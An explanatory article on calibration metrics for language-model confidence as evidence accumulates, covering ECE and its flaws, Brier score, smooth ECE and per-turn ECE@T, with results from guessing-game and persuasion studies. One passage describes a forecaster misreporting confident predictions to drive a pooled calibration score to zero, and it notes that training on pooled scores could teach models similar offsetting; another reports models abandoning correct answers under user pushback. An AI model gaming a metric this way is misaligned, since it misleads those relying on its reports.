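# Calibration metrics for confidence scored as evidence accumulates

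## Confidence, calibration and evidence that arrives in stages

A calibration metric measures how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right. If a system is 80% sure of each of a hundred answers, about eighty should be correct. Meteorologists worked out how to check this for rain forecasts, and machine-learning researchers later did the same for image classifiers and language models. Nearly all of these checks assume one answer to one fixed input. In a conversation, a document search or a medical work-up, the input keeps growing, and the system could answer at any point. In 2026, several research groups published metrics that score confidence at each of those points.

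A guessing game is the simplest case. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Caiqi Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) have language models guess a secret city from a growing list of clues. After every clue the model has to name one city, and the researchers record how confident it is in that guess. In one game, where the secret city is Bogor, Indonesia, the first four clues are that the city is in Asia, lies inland, has a tropical climate and is in Southeast Asia. Suppose the model names Chiang Mai after the fourth clue. The guess is wrong but sensible, because Chiang Mai fits all four clues. Vientiane fits them too. If the model had named Bogor, it would have been right only by luck, since nothing in the clues favours Bogor over the other two. Confidence should be low at this point and rise as later clues rule cities out.

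Confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that a system attaches to an answer or, before it has produced one, to its chance of answering correctly. An answer's correctness is 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it does not, so Chiang Mai gets 0 however reasonable it was. A stage is a point at which one more piece of information has arrived; in a dialogue, each turn is a stage. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) uses the term "evidence state" for the question together with the evidence available at a given moment. Two players at the same stage can be in different evidence states. At stage two, one might know "Asia, inland" and the other "tropical, Southeast Asia", and their chances of naming the city may differ as a result.

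### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the definition that work on language models has since taken over. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the system's answer, $Y$ for the correct one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. The system is perfectly calibrated if

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

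Confidence scores are perfectly calibrated when 80% of the answers with confidence 0.8 are correct, and likewise at every other level. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, so a single wrong answer at 0.8 is not evidence for or against it.

No one can check the condition exactly, because confidence varies continuously and a test set may hold only one answer at 0.8137. The usual remedy is to sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. Expected calibration error (ECE) does this with $M$ bins. If bin $B_m$ holds $|B_m|$ of the $n$ answers, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that are correct and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their mean confidence, then

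$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

For example, a set of twenty answers might include ten with confidence 0.9, of which six are right, and ten with confidence 0.5, of which five are right. The gap between accuracy and confidence is |0.6 − 0.9| = 0.3 in the upper bin and |0.5 − 0.5| = 0 in the lower bin. Each bin holds half of the answers, so ECE = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. Confidence therefore differs from accuracy by 15 percentage points on average, and papers that report ECE as a percentage would list it as 15.

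Methods of computing calibration error differ enough to affect comparisons between published figures. Guo and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of equal width. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses ten bins with equal numbers of predictions in each. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that squares each gap, which would change the 0.15 above to 0.045.

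A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the accuracy of each bin on the vertical. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. The worked example has one point on the diagonal, at 0.5, and one well below it, at confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.6. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence and points above it underconfidence, a distinction that ECE loses by taking absolute values. Guo and colleagues used these diagrams to compare a small image classifier from 1998 with a 110-layer one from 2016. The newer network was more accurate, but its confidence was far higher than its accuracy, while the older one stayed close to the diagonal. Guo and colleagues also note that the diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap may be based on only a few cases.

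The comparison is older than neural networks. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 rain forecasts from the United States Weather Bureau in this way. When forecasters put the chance of rain below 20%, it rained 7% of the time. When they put it at 80% or more, it rained only half the time. Rain was more frequent when forecasters gave it a higher probability, but the probabilities themselves were badly off.

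Brier's paper is better known for a score that needs no bins. In the form now usual for right-or-wrong answers, the Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, so 0 is perfect and lower is better. (Brier summed over every possible outcome, rain and no rain alike, which doubles the figure and gives a scale from 0 to 2.) The score rewards honesty. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and the system reports confidence $c$, the expected score is

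$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $c = q$. No bluff or hedge improves on reporting the actual chance, and statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

The Brier score also rewards telling cases apart. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) sets out a split that Murphy discovered in 1973: the Brier score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so, confusingly, a low value is good. Resolution is the spread of the bins' accuracies around the overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on how many answers are right in total. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the formula for a finite number of bins, and it applies directly to the twenty answers. Overall accuracy is 11 out of 20, or 0.55. Reliability is 0.5 × 0.3²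 = 0.045, which is again the squared version of ECE. Resolution is only 0.0025, because the two bins' accuracies, 0.6 and 0.5, are close. Uncertainty is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. The Brier score is therefore 0.045 − 0.0025 + 0.2475 = 0.29, worse than the 0.2475 a system would get by reporting 0.55 every time.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. This interpretation comes from medicine, where *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) showed that the area equals the probability of rating a random diseased patient as more suspicious than a random healthy one. Chance-level ranking gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving them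 all leaves it unchanged.

The table applies the three scores to the same twenty answers under four different assignments of confidence.

| Confidence on the two groups of ten | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5, as above | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 and 0.5, corrected to match accuracy | 0 | 0.245 | 0.55 |
| 0.55 on every answer | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.50 |
| 1 on each right answer, 0 on each wrong one | 0 | 0 | 1 |

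Correcting the scale eliminates ECE but leaves AUROC unchanged. The same thing happens with real data. Li and colleagues applied Platt scaling, a fitted curve that rescales scores without reordering them, to the language model Kimi K2.6's confidence in its emergency-room diagnoses. The Brier score fell from 0.219 to 0.124, while AUROC stayed at 0.686. The constant 0.55 in the third row is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to trust. For this reason, Tian and colleagues and most later work report ECE alongside a score that depends on discrimination.

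### Four ways to obtain a confidence

All of these scores take a numerical confidence as input, but a language model produces text, so researchers have to extract one from it. Four methods recur in the work on staged evidence.

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask the model to state it in words or digits, which is called verbalized confidence. In an early example from *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), GPT-3 subtracts 55 from 952, answers 897 and adds "61%" or "medium". Caiqi Zhang and colleagues show the model the question and its proposed answer, ask for a number from 0 to 100 and divide it by 100. In a variant, the model reasons step by step before giving the number. Other prompts offer a list of phrases. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten classes, from "No chance" for 0.0–0.1 to "Almost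 certain" for 0.9–1.0. Tian and colleagues tried both digits and phrases, and compared prompts that ask for the answer and confidence at once with prompts that ask for the confidence in a second round. With GPT-3.5 on trivia questions, the simplest of these prompts gave an ECE of 0.068, against 0.140 for a confidence computed from repeated sampling.

Asking a model to state its confidence works on any model that writes text, but Li and colleagues point out that the answer is ambiguous. A model that writes "80%" has also assigned some probability to writing "80%", and it is unclear which of the two to trust.

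To measure confidence by self-consistency, the researcher asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the sampling, and calculates the fraction of samples that agree with the answer being tested. The model is never asked how confident it is. If 12 of 20 samples name Chiang Mai, the confidence in Chiang Mai is 0.6. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) counts the tested answer as one of the samples, so its confidence can never be zero. The method multiplies the compute needed by the number of samples, and with free-form answers a person or another model has to decide whether two differently worded answers are the same.

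Agreement is also weaker evidence of truth than it looks. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), the correlation between self-consistency and the correctness of the majority answer was positive in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, but never above 0.6. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer was wrong in 48% of the cases where at least 80% of its samples agreed. Because a model can make the same mistake every time, self-consistency is worth keeping separate from the success rate, the share of repeated answers from one evidence state that are correct. If all twenty samples wrongly name Chiang Mai, self-consistency is 1 and the success rate is 0. Computing the success rate requires the reference answer, so it can serve as a yardstick for confidence, but the system can't use it as its confidence during the game.

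Sequence likelihood comes from inside the model. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a probability given everything before it. Zhaohan Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, combine the probabilities of the tokens in an answer $r$ like this:

$$c = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{w \in r} \log p(w \mid \text{all preceding tokens})\right),$$

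where $|r|$ is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a product of 0.36, and the cube root of that is about 0.71. Without the division by length, long answers would look doubtful merely for being long. The method costs almost nothing, but it needs access to token probabilities, which many commercial models do not expose. It also measures confidence in a wording. Kadavath and colleagues note that "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer to a question about presidents, and a model has to divide its probability among all such phrasings.

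Kadavath and colleagues' own method, P(True), avoids the problem of wording by asking a second question. After the model produces an answer, the researcher shows it the question and the proposed answer and asks whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False. The researcher then reads the probability the model gives to the "True" option as its next token, without having it write a reply. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was close to 0.5 for typical answers and poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration, and on short-answer tasks it also helped to show the model several of its other attempts at the same question. Caiqi Zhang and colleagues use the same method with a different question for P(Sufficient), which asks whether the information so far makes the answer the only correct one.

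These four numbers can differ for the same guess in the same game. An ECE therefore describes a model together with the method used to extract its confidence, and a finding that "the model is overconfident" may hold for one method but not another.

### What changes when evidence arrives in stages

When the input is fixed, confidence mostly helps a user judge how far to trust an answer. When the system can request more evidence, confidence also has to guide what the system does next. Li and colleagues give the example of a patient who has been tired for two months. Iron deficiency looks likely, and a hasty doctor would stop there, but a careful one would order more blood tests, which may reveal coeliac disease, an autoimmune condition that keeps the body from absorbing iron properly. After every result, a diagnostic system must similarly choose whether to answer, request more evidence, or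 abstain and hand the case to someone else.

A common rule is to answer only when confidence is above some threshold, and how well the rule works depends on calibration. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses four, and abstaining earns nothing. Answering then gains points on average when the chance of being right exceeds 0.8. The system in the worked example would answer all ten questions on which its confidence was 0.9, get six right and four wrong, and lose ten points. If its confidence had been a calibrated 0.6, it would have abstained and asked for another clue.

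A score computed only on final answers would miss much of this, because the decision to stop early happens at the earlier stages, when there is little evidence. One might want to know three separate things about those stages.

To test whether confidence is calibrated after the fourth clue, one would collect the guesses made at that point across many games and check whether those with confidence 0.6 are correct 60% of the time. Zhaohan Zhang and colleagues require this at every turn of a conversation, so that good calibration at the opening question cannot make up for bad calibration later.

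Between stages, confidence should change by about as much as the chance of a correct answer. If a clue raises the chance of naming the city from 0.2 to 0.5, confidence should rise by about 0.3, and if a clue adds nothing, confidence should not change. A system can have the right average confidence at every stage and still fail to do this if it raises its confidence in games where the new clue was useless but not in games where the clue was decisive.

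Researchers differ on when evidence is sufficient for a confident answer. Caiqi Zhang and colleagues treat evidence as sufficient when it leaves only one possible answer. By that definition, a model that correctly guesses Bogor by luck after four clues should report low confidence, because the clues still fit other answers. Li and colleagues define sufficiency by the success rate, so the same clues may be enough for a model that already knows a good deal about the subject but not for another model.

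## Why standard expected calibration error misleads when evidence accumulates

ECE summarizes a set of answers in one number, which depends on the choice of bins, the number of answers and tiny shifts in confidence, as well as on how well calibrated the system is. This is true even when every question has a fixed input. Staged evidence adds more problems because each question supplies several answers, made with different amounts of evidence. Scoring each stage separately removes some of these added problems, but it leaves all the original ones and makes one of them worse.

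### The effect of the bins

Suppose a system answers two kinds of question equally often. It gets every question of the first kind wrong, with confidence 0.49, and every question of the second kind right, with confidence 0.51. With ten equal-width bins, a boundary at 0.5 separates the two kinds. Accuracy and mean confidence differ by 0.49 in each of the two occupied bins, so ECE is 0.49. With eleven bins, both kinds fall into the middle bin, where accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.5, so ECE is 0. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of this form and cites two earlier studies in which the number of bins affected which of two models looked better calibrated.

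The same example shows that ECE is discontinuous. If the system had reported exactly 0.5 on every question, ECE would be 0 with any bins. Shifting the reports by 0.01 can raise it to 0.49, and a much smaller shift can raise it about as much. Better bins cannot remove this jump, because it also occurs under the exact definition of ECE, which compares accuracy with confidence at every value. *How Flawed Is ECE?* works out in general where such jumps occur.

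Errors can also cancel inside a bin. ECE averages the signed errors in a bin (correctness minus confidence) before taking the absolute value, a step that *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) writes out. For example, if nine of ten answers with confidence 0.62 are right and four of ten with confidence 0.68 are right, each group is off by 0.28, in opposite directions. But in a bin from 0.6 to 0.7 containing these 20 answers, mean confidence is 0.65 and accuracy is 13 out of 20, also 0.65, so the gap is 0.

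In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved that, with unlimited data, the calibration error measured by averaging within bins never exceeds the true error. For any fixed set of bins, they could construct a case with a binned error of 0 and a true error of at least 0.49. When they measured a recalibrated image classifier, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that. Neural networks are prone to this problem because their confidences cluster near 1. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) note that one or two of the usual 10 to 20 bins then contribute most of the score. When a technique lowers ECE, it can be hard to tell whether calibration improved or more errors cancelled within bins.

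### Small samples

Narrower bins leave less room for cancellation, but each one holds fewer answers and so gives a noisier accuracy. The noise pushes ECE upwards. Take a bin of $n$ independent answers, all with confidence $p$ and all with a true chance $p$ of being right. The share of correct answers varies around $p$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and for a roughly normal distribution the mean absolute deviation is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times that:

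$$\mathbb{E}\,|\text{acc} - p| \approx 0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

In a perfectly calibrated bin of 20 answers at confidence 0.7, the expected absolute gap between accuracy and confidence is still 0.08. ECE uses the absolute value of each bin's gap, so positive and negative gaps do not cancel. A perfectly calibrated system with 200 answers spread evenly over ten bins would have an ECE of about 0.07, and quadrupling the number of answers would only halve it.

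Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, tested ECE by simulation. They took the confidences of a real image classifier, generated outcomes for which those confidences were perfectly calibrated, and computed ECE on samples of 200 answers with 15 bins. Over a million repetitions, ECE was consistently large even though the true error was zero. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, because any chance gap between confidence and accuracy counts as error. In another simulation, they could reliably detect miscalibration from fewer than 500 answers only if it exceeded 10 percentage points. Detecting an error of 2 points took more than 10,000 answers.

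ECE understates the error when there are too few bins and overstates it when there are too many. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that for a fixed number of answers, ECE rises with the number of bins. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size but also depends on the true relation between confidence and accuracy, which is what the researcher is trying to find out. Yet researchers rarely justify their binning, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026).

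### Rewarding uninformative confidence

Giving every answer the overall accuracy as its confidence yields an ECE of 0, as the constant 0.55 did in the earlier example. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, proved the stronger result that replacing all of a system's confidences with their average never raises ECE, whatever the outcomes, because all the signed errors can then offset one another before the absolute value is taken.

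In their example, each event has its own true probability, somewhere between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who reports these probabilities exactly will rarely repeat a number. Without bins, ECE therefore compares each forecast with a single outcome and comes out to at least 1/3, while a forecaster who always says 0.5 has an ECE close to 0. Binning reduces the first forecaster's disadvantage but does not reverse it.

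*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that when most answers are right, uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low ECE. One such case is the last stage of a guessing game, when the clues nearly identify the city.

### Replacements for binned ECE

The simplest improvement is to give each bin the same number of answers. Roelofs and colleagues found that this reduced bias for every binned estimator they tested. Their own estimator, ECE-sweep, also chooses the number of bins. It starts with two and adds more as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. This rule assumes that accuracy truly rises with confidence and that any dip is noise. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECE-sweep for all its measurements of language models.

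Another approach, a debiased estimator from meteorology, subtracts an estimate of the noise from each bin's squared gap. That noise is $p(1-p)/n$, the expected squared gap in a calibrated bin. Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of answers this estimator requires grows with the square root of the number of bins, while the number the ordinary estimator requires grows in proportion to the number of bins. In Roelofs and colleagues' simulations, the debiased estimator did better on perfectly calibrated models and ECE-sweep did better on realistic, miscalibrated ones.

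Smooth ECE dispenses with bins. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, average the signed errors around each point $t$ on the confidence scale, using a bell curve $K_\sigma$ of width $\sigma$ to give nearby answers more weight than distant ones. With $c_i$ for the confidence of answer $i$ and $y_i$ for its correctness,

$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K_\sigma(t, c_i)\,(y_i - c_i)\right| dt.$$

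A wider curve averages out more of the error, so $\text{smECE}_\sigma$ falls as $\sigma$ grows. Błasiok and Nakkiran choose the width where $\text{smECE}_\sigma$ equals $\sigma$, so the user has nothing to tune. For the system with confidences 0.49 and 0.51, smooth ECE is about 0.06, whereas binned ECE is 0 or 0.49 depending on the bins. As the two confidences move closer together, smooth ECE falls continuously to 0.

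Smooth ECE approximates the distance from calibration, which Błasiok and colleagues define as the smallest average change in confidence that would make a system perfectly calibrated. In the example, that distance is 0.01, since moving both confidences to 0.5 is enough. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains that the distance has no jumps because changing the confidences by a small amount on average changes the distance by at most that amount. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) proved that computing the distance exactly is NP-hard in general, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist. Smooth ECE is easy to compute and always lies between half the distance and twice the square root of the distance.

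This approach also treats cancellation differently. In the bin with confidences 0.62 and 0.68, Kumar and colleagues would count an error of 0.28. The distance from calibration is at most 0.03, because setting every confidence to 0.65 makes the bin calibrated. A user who treats 0.62 and 0.68 as nearly the same loses little when they are merged. But a program that accepts answers only above 0.65 would keep the answers at 0.68, which are 40% accurate, and discard those at 0.62, which are 90% accurate. A small distance from calibration therefore doesn't guarantee good decisions when a threshold determines whether to ask for more evidence.

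None of these measures penalises the constant confidence. Under Hartline and colleagues' replacement, averaged two-bin calibration error, reporting the true probabilities at least gives the lowest expected score, so the constant cannot beat them on average. The measure splits the confidence scale in two, squares the total signed error on each side, and averages over all possible split points. The constant's error still tends to 0 as the sample grows, as it must for any calibrated confidence.

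*Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes MacroCE, a metric that does penalise constant confidence. It averages the error over right answers and over wrong answers separately, then takes the mean of the two, so any constant scores 0.5. This makes it a poor fit for staged evidence. When the first four clues still fit several cities, low confidence in every guess is correct, but MacroCE would score it no better than full confidence in every guess.

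The Brier score needs no bins and works for any number of answers, but *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) points out that it mixes accuracy with calibration. As evidence accumulates, the score can therefore improve while calibration stays the same. A system that reports 0.5 at a stage where half its answers are right is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. If it reports 0.9 at a later stage where 90% are right, it is still perfectly calibrated, but its score improves to 0.09.

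Recent evaluations of language models mostly keep binned ECE and add checks to it. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses ten equal-width bins, notes that the results are sensitive to that choice, and adds smoothed reliability diagrams and a signed gap (mean confidence minus accuracy). *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) supplements its ten-bin ECE with equal-count bins and smooth estimators. Binning can be the better choice when a system reports only a few distinct values. Błasiok and Nakkiran give the example of Finnish rain forecasts in multiples of 10%, where each value can reasonably be its own bin. The same would apply to a language model that states its confidence in round numbers.

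### Opposite errors at different stages

ECE and these replacements all take the same input, a list of confidences, each paired with a 0 or a 1. If the list pools several stages, it no longer records which answers came early. Suppose a system plays 100 games, guesses once early and once late in each game, and reports a confidence of 0.6 every time.

| Answers | Confidence | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
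|---|---|---|---|
| Early stage (100) | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| Late stage (100) | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Both stages pooled (200) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

The pooled ECE is 0, although confidence is off by 0.3 at each stage. Smooth ECE and the distance from calibration are also 0, because the pooled list is perfectly calibrated. Finer bins don't help, because all 200 answers have the same confidence. A system that answers as soon as its confidence exceeds 0.5 would still answer at the early stage and be wrong 70% of the time, while waiting would reduce its error rate to 10%.

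Reporting other scores alongside pooled ECE helps only partly. The pooled Brier score does reflect the problem, since it is 0.24 and would fall to 0.15 if the system reported 0.3 early and 0.9 late. But in the score's decomposition, the whole difference appears as resolution and none as reliability, so a calibration error looks like a failure to tell cases apart. Pooled AUROC is also misleading, because the same change would raise it from 0.5 to 0.81 even though the system would still give every answer within a stage the same confidence and so could not tell a good early guess from a bad one.

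Cancellation can make pooled ECE lower than the weighted average of the stages' ECEs, but never higher, if they all use the same bins. This is because the pooled signed gap in each bin is a weighted average of the gaps at the separate stages. Zhaohan Zhang and colleagues proved the corresponding result for perfect calibration, that a model calibrated at every turn is also calibrated on the pooled answers. The table shows that a model can be calibrated on the pooled answers without being calibrated at every turn.

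In their experiments, they asked Llama 3.1 8B trivia questions, challenged its answers over up to five turns, and measured its confidence by sequence likelihood. ECE was 6.4% at the first turn and 26.4% at the second, but only 9.4% for all turns pooled. Smooth ECE on the pooled answers was 9.3%, so smoothing made almost no difference. Cancellation may not explain all of the drop from 26.4%, because the pool also includes the first turn, and the later turns may also have had lower ECE than the second.

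A forecaster can also exploit pooling deliberately. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, describe a series of events in three equal blocks: fair coin flips, then events that never happen, then events that always happen. An honest forecaster reports 0.5, then 0, then 1, and has a small but nonzero ECE unless the coin landed heads exactly half the time. If there were too many heads, a strategic forecaster keeps reporting 0.5 for a few of the events it knows will not happen, until exactly half of its 0.5 forecasts have come true. It reduces its ECE to 0 by misreporting events it was certain about.

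Gokul and colleagues proved that when outcomes arrive one at a time, no calibration measure that separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts in large samples can remove this incentive completely. Such a measure can, however, make the possible gain extremely small. A model in a guessing game usually gets no feedback on whether its early guesses were right, so it could not offset its earlier errors so precisely. Training a model to minimise a pooled score could still lead it to offset overconfidence at early stages with underconfidence at late ones.

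### Long dialogues and dependent answers

Pooling also gives more weight to longer dialogues. If 50 games end after two turns and 50 last ten turns, the long games supply 500 of the 600 answers. Suppose confidence matches accuracy in the short games and is 0.2 too high in the long ones. Mean confidence then exceeds accuracy by 0.17 over all answers, but by only 0.10 if each game counts equally. When a game stops as soon as the player finds the city, the long games are also the hard ones, so the pooled score mostly measures calibration on hard games.

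The right weighting depends on whether the goal is to assess calibration for a typical answer or a typical dialogue. Zhaohan Zhang and colleagues use both weightings. Their pooled score, ECE@D, counts every answer equally, while the loss they use to train a confidence estimator averages over the turns in each dialogue, then over dialogues.

Additional answers to the same problem also add less information than answers to different problems. Suppose a bin holds 100 answers at confidence 0.7, all from a perfectly calibrated system. If they come from 100 unrelated problems, the formula for small samples gives an expected gap of 0.04. If they come from ten problems, and the system repeats one answer over ten turns in each, that answer is right all ten times or wrong all ten times. The bin then contains only ten independent results, and the expected gap is 0.12. Real dialogues fall between these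 two cases, since a model may change its answer when a clue arrives. Dependence between answers thus increases both the upward bias of ECE and its uncertainty.

The usual way to estimate that uncertainty is the bootstrap, which recomputes the score on many samples of the same size, drawn from the data with replacement, to see how much it varies. *Calibration without Ground Truth* redraws single examples, which is appropriate when every question has one answer. Błasiok and Nakkiran's accuracy guarantee for smooth ECE also assumes independent answers. In staged data only the problems are independent, so the bootstrap should redraw whole problems with all their stages. Redrawing single answers would treat a mistake repeated at ten stages as ten separate pieces of evidence and make the interval too narrow. For the same reason, a correction such as Platt scaling should be fitted on one set of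 problems and tested on another.

Redrawing whole problems does not remove the upward bias, because every new sample has noise of its own.

### What scoring by stage can cure

Computing ECE separately at each stage, as ECE@T does, prevents an early error from cancelling a late one. It also prevents longer dialogues from counting more within each score, since a dialogue supplies at most one answer per stage. Those answers are independent if the problems are. Scores from different stages still depend on one another, so to test whether ECE really rose between the second turn and the fifth, a researcher should resample whole problems and recompute the difference each time.

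Each stage's score still depends on the choice of bins, changes discontinuously, and allows errors to cancel within a bin. It also still rewards uninformative confidence. A system that reported 0.3 for every early answer in the table and 0.9 for every late one would have an ECE of 0 at both stages, using only how far the game had progressed. InfoECE groups answers by the share of information received instead of by confidence, but it also averages signed errors within each group before taking the absolute value, so errors can still cancel.

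Scoring each turn separately worsens ECE's small-sample bias, because each score uses fewer answers. With ten evenly filled bins, a perfectly calibrated system has an expected ECE of about 0.045 on 500 answers and 0.14 on 50. If 500 dialogues begin and only 50 reach the fifth turn, the system's expected ECE would roughly triple even though its calibration stayed perfect. Comparing turns therefore requires equal numbers of answers at each turn or an estimator that corrects for the bias. If the longest dialogues are also the hardest, equal numbers are not enough, and the comparison should use the same problems at every turn.

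Answers at the same stage can still rest on very different evidence. Suppose half the games receive a decisive second clue, after which 90% of guesses are right, and the other half receive a useless one, after which 30% are right. A system that reports 0.6 in every game has an ECE of 0 at stage two, by the same arithmetic as in the table. Grouping the games by how useful the clue was would expose the error, but would leave even fewer answers in each group.

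## Scoring each turn separately

Zhaohan Zhang and colleagues turned the requirement of calibration at every turn into a metric, ECE@T. To compute it, a researcher takes only the answers that a system gave at turn $T$ and calculates ECE as usual. If $D_T$ is the set of those answers and $B_{T,k}$ holds the ones whose confidence falls in the $k$-th of $K$ equal-width bins, then

$$\text{ECE@}T = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_{T,k}|}{|D_T|}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_{T,k}) - \text{conf}(B_{T,k})\bigr|.$$

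A set of five-turn dialogues thus gets five scores, ECE@1 to ECE@5. The pooled counterpart, ECE@D, puts the answers from every turn of the data set $D$ into a single set of bins:

$$\text{ECE@D} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{|D|}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_k) - \text{conf}(B_k)\bigr|.$$

For the system that always reported 0.6 and had an accuracy of 0.3 early and 0.9 late, the score at each turn is 0.3 and ECE@D is 0.

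### A question, then persuasion

Zhaohan Zhang and colleagues built the metric for conversations in which the user pushes back. At the first turn, the model receives only a question and has to answer in one to four words. At each later turn, it receives a message drawn at random from a set of eight, which GPT-5 wrote to represent known persuasion tactics. The messages include the question "Are you certain about that?", an insult calling the response stupid, an appeal to what most people think, and a suggestion of a different answer, and none of them gives a reason to abandon a correct answer.

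The questions came from TriviaQA (trivia), SciQ (school science) and Natural Questions (queries typed into a search engine), with 1,000 test questions from each. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and GPT-3.5 judged whether their answers were correct. The researchers measured confidence by sequence likelihood, sequence likelihood after Platt scaling, self-consistency, verbalized confidence and P(True). The table gives the results for Llama on TriviaQA, in percent. Its last two rows are calibrators the researchers trained.

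| Source of confidence | ECE@1 | ECE@2 | ECE@D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 6.4 | 26.4 | 9.4 |
| Sequence likelihood, Platt-scaled | 12.9 | 26.4 | 11.5 |
| Self-consistency | 19.8 | 28.1 | 25.5 |
| Verbalized confidence | 22.0 | 41.7 | 25.9 |
| P(True) | 22.9 | 32.5 | 23.3 |
| DCal (trained on pooled turns) | 6.6 | 21.3 | 8.4 |
| MTCal (trained turn by turn) | 5.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

A single persuasive message raised calibration error in 42 of 45 cases (ECE@2 was higher than ECE@1) across the three models, three question sets and five untrained or Platt-scaled signals. Averaged over question sets and methods, the rise was about 10 percentage points for Llama and Qwen and 3 for Gemma. A different mix of questions cannot explain the rise, because every conversation includes at least one persuasive message and so ECE@1 and ECE@2 cover the same questions.

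The second-turn errors were mostly overconfidence. Llama changed right answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse, and its sequence likelihood often rose when it did so. In 23.7% of the conversations where likelihood increased, the answer went from right to wrong.

The conversation history seems to cause much of the damage to sequence likelihood. Zhaohan Zhang and colleagues also computed the likelihood of each turn's answer given only the original question. For Llama, ECE@2 was then 8.1%, and ECE stayed between 7.0% and 9.4% over all five turns. The history plausibly hurts calibration because once a user has proposed an answer, repeating it becomes a likely continuation whether or not it is true. Without the history, Qwen's ECE also stayed roughly constant, but at 20% to 25%, because its likelihood was badly calibrated from the start.

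### The result depends on the signal

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on TriviaQA in a similar way, with a challenge at turn two that always included a plausible wrong answer. Accuracy on 195 questions fell from 0.59 to 0.44. ECE rose from 0.23 to 0.41 for sequence likelihood, fell from 0.50 to 0.38 for verbalized confidence, and barely changed for P(True), from 0.22 to 0.20. Zhaohan Zhang and colleagues had found that ECE rose for all three measures with the same model and question set. The two studies used different messages and prompts, and Tran's sample is small, so it is hard to say why the results differ.

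The fall in ECE for verbalized confidence was not an improvement. Mean stated confidence was 0.28 at the first turn and 0.10 at the second, about 0.3 below accuracy both times. At the first turn, ECE was much larger than this gap, so some answers must have been overconfident, though most were underconfident. At the second turn, ECE was only slightly larger than the gap, so nearly all the remaining error was underconfidence. ECE@T reflects the smaller total error but not the shift from mixed errors to almost entirely underconfidence, so a signed gap or a reliability diagram for each turn is a useful addition.

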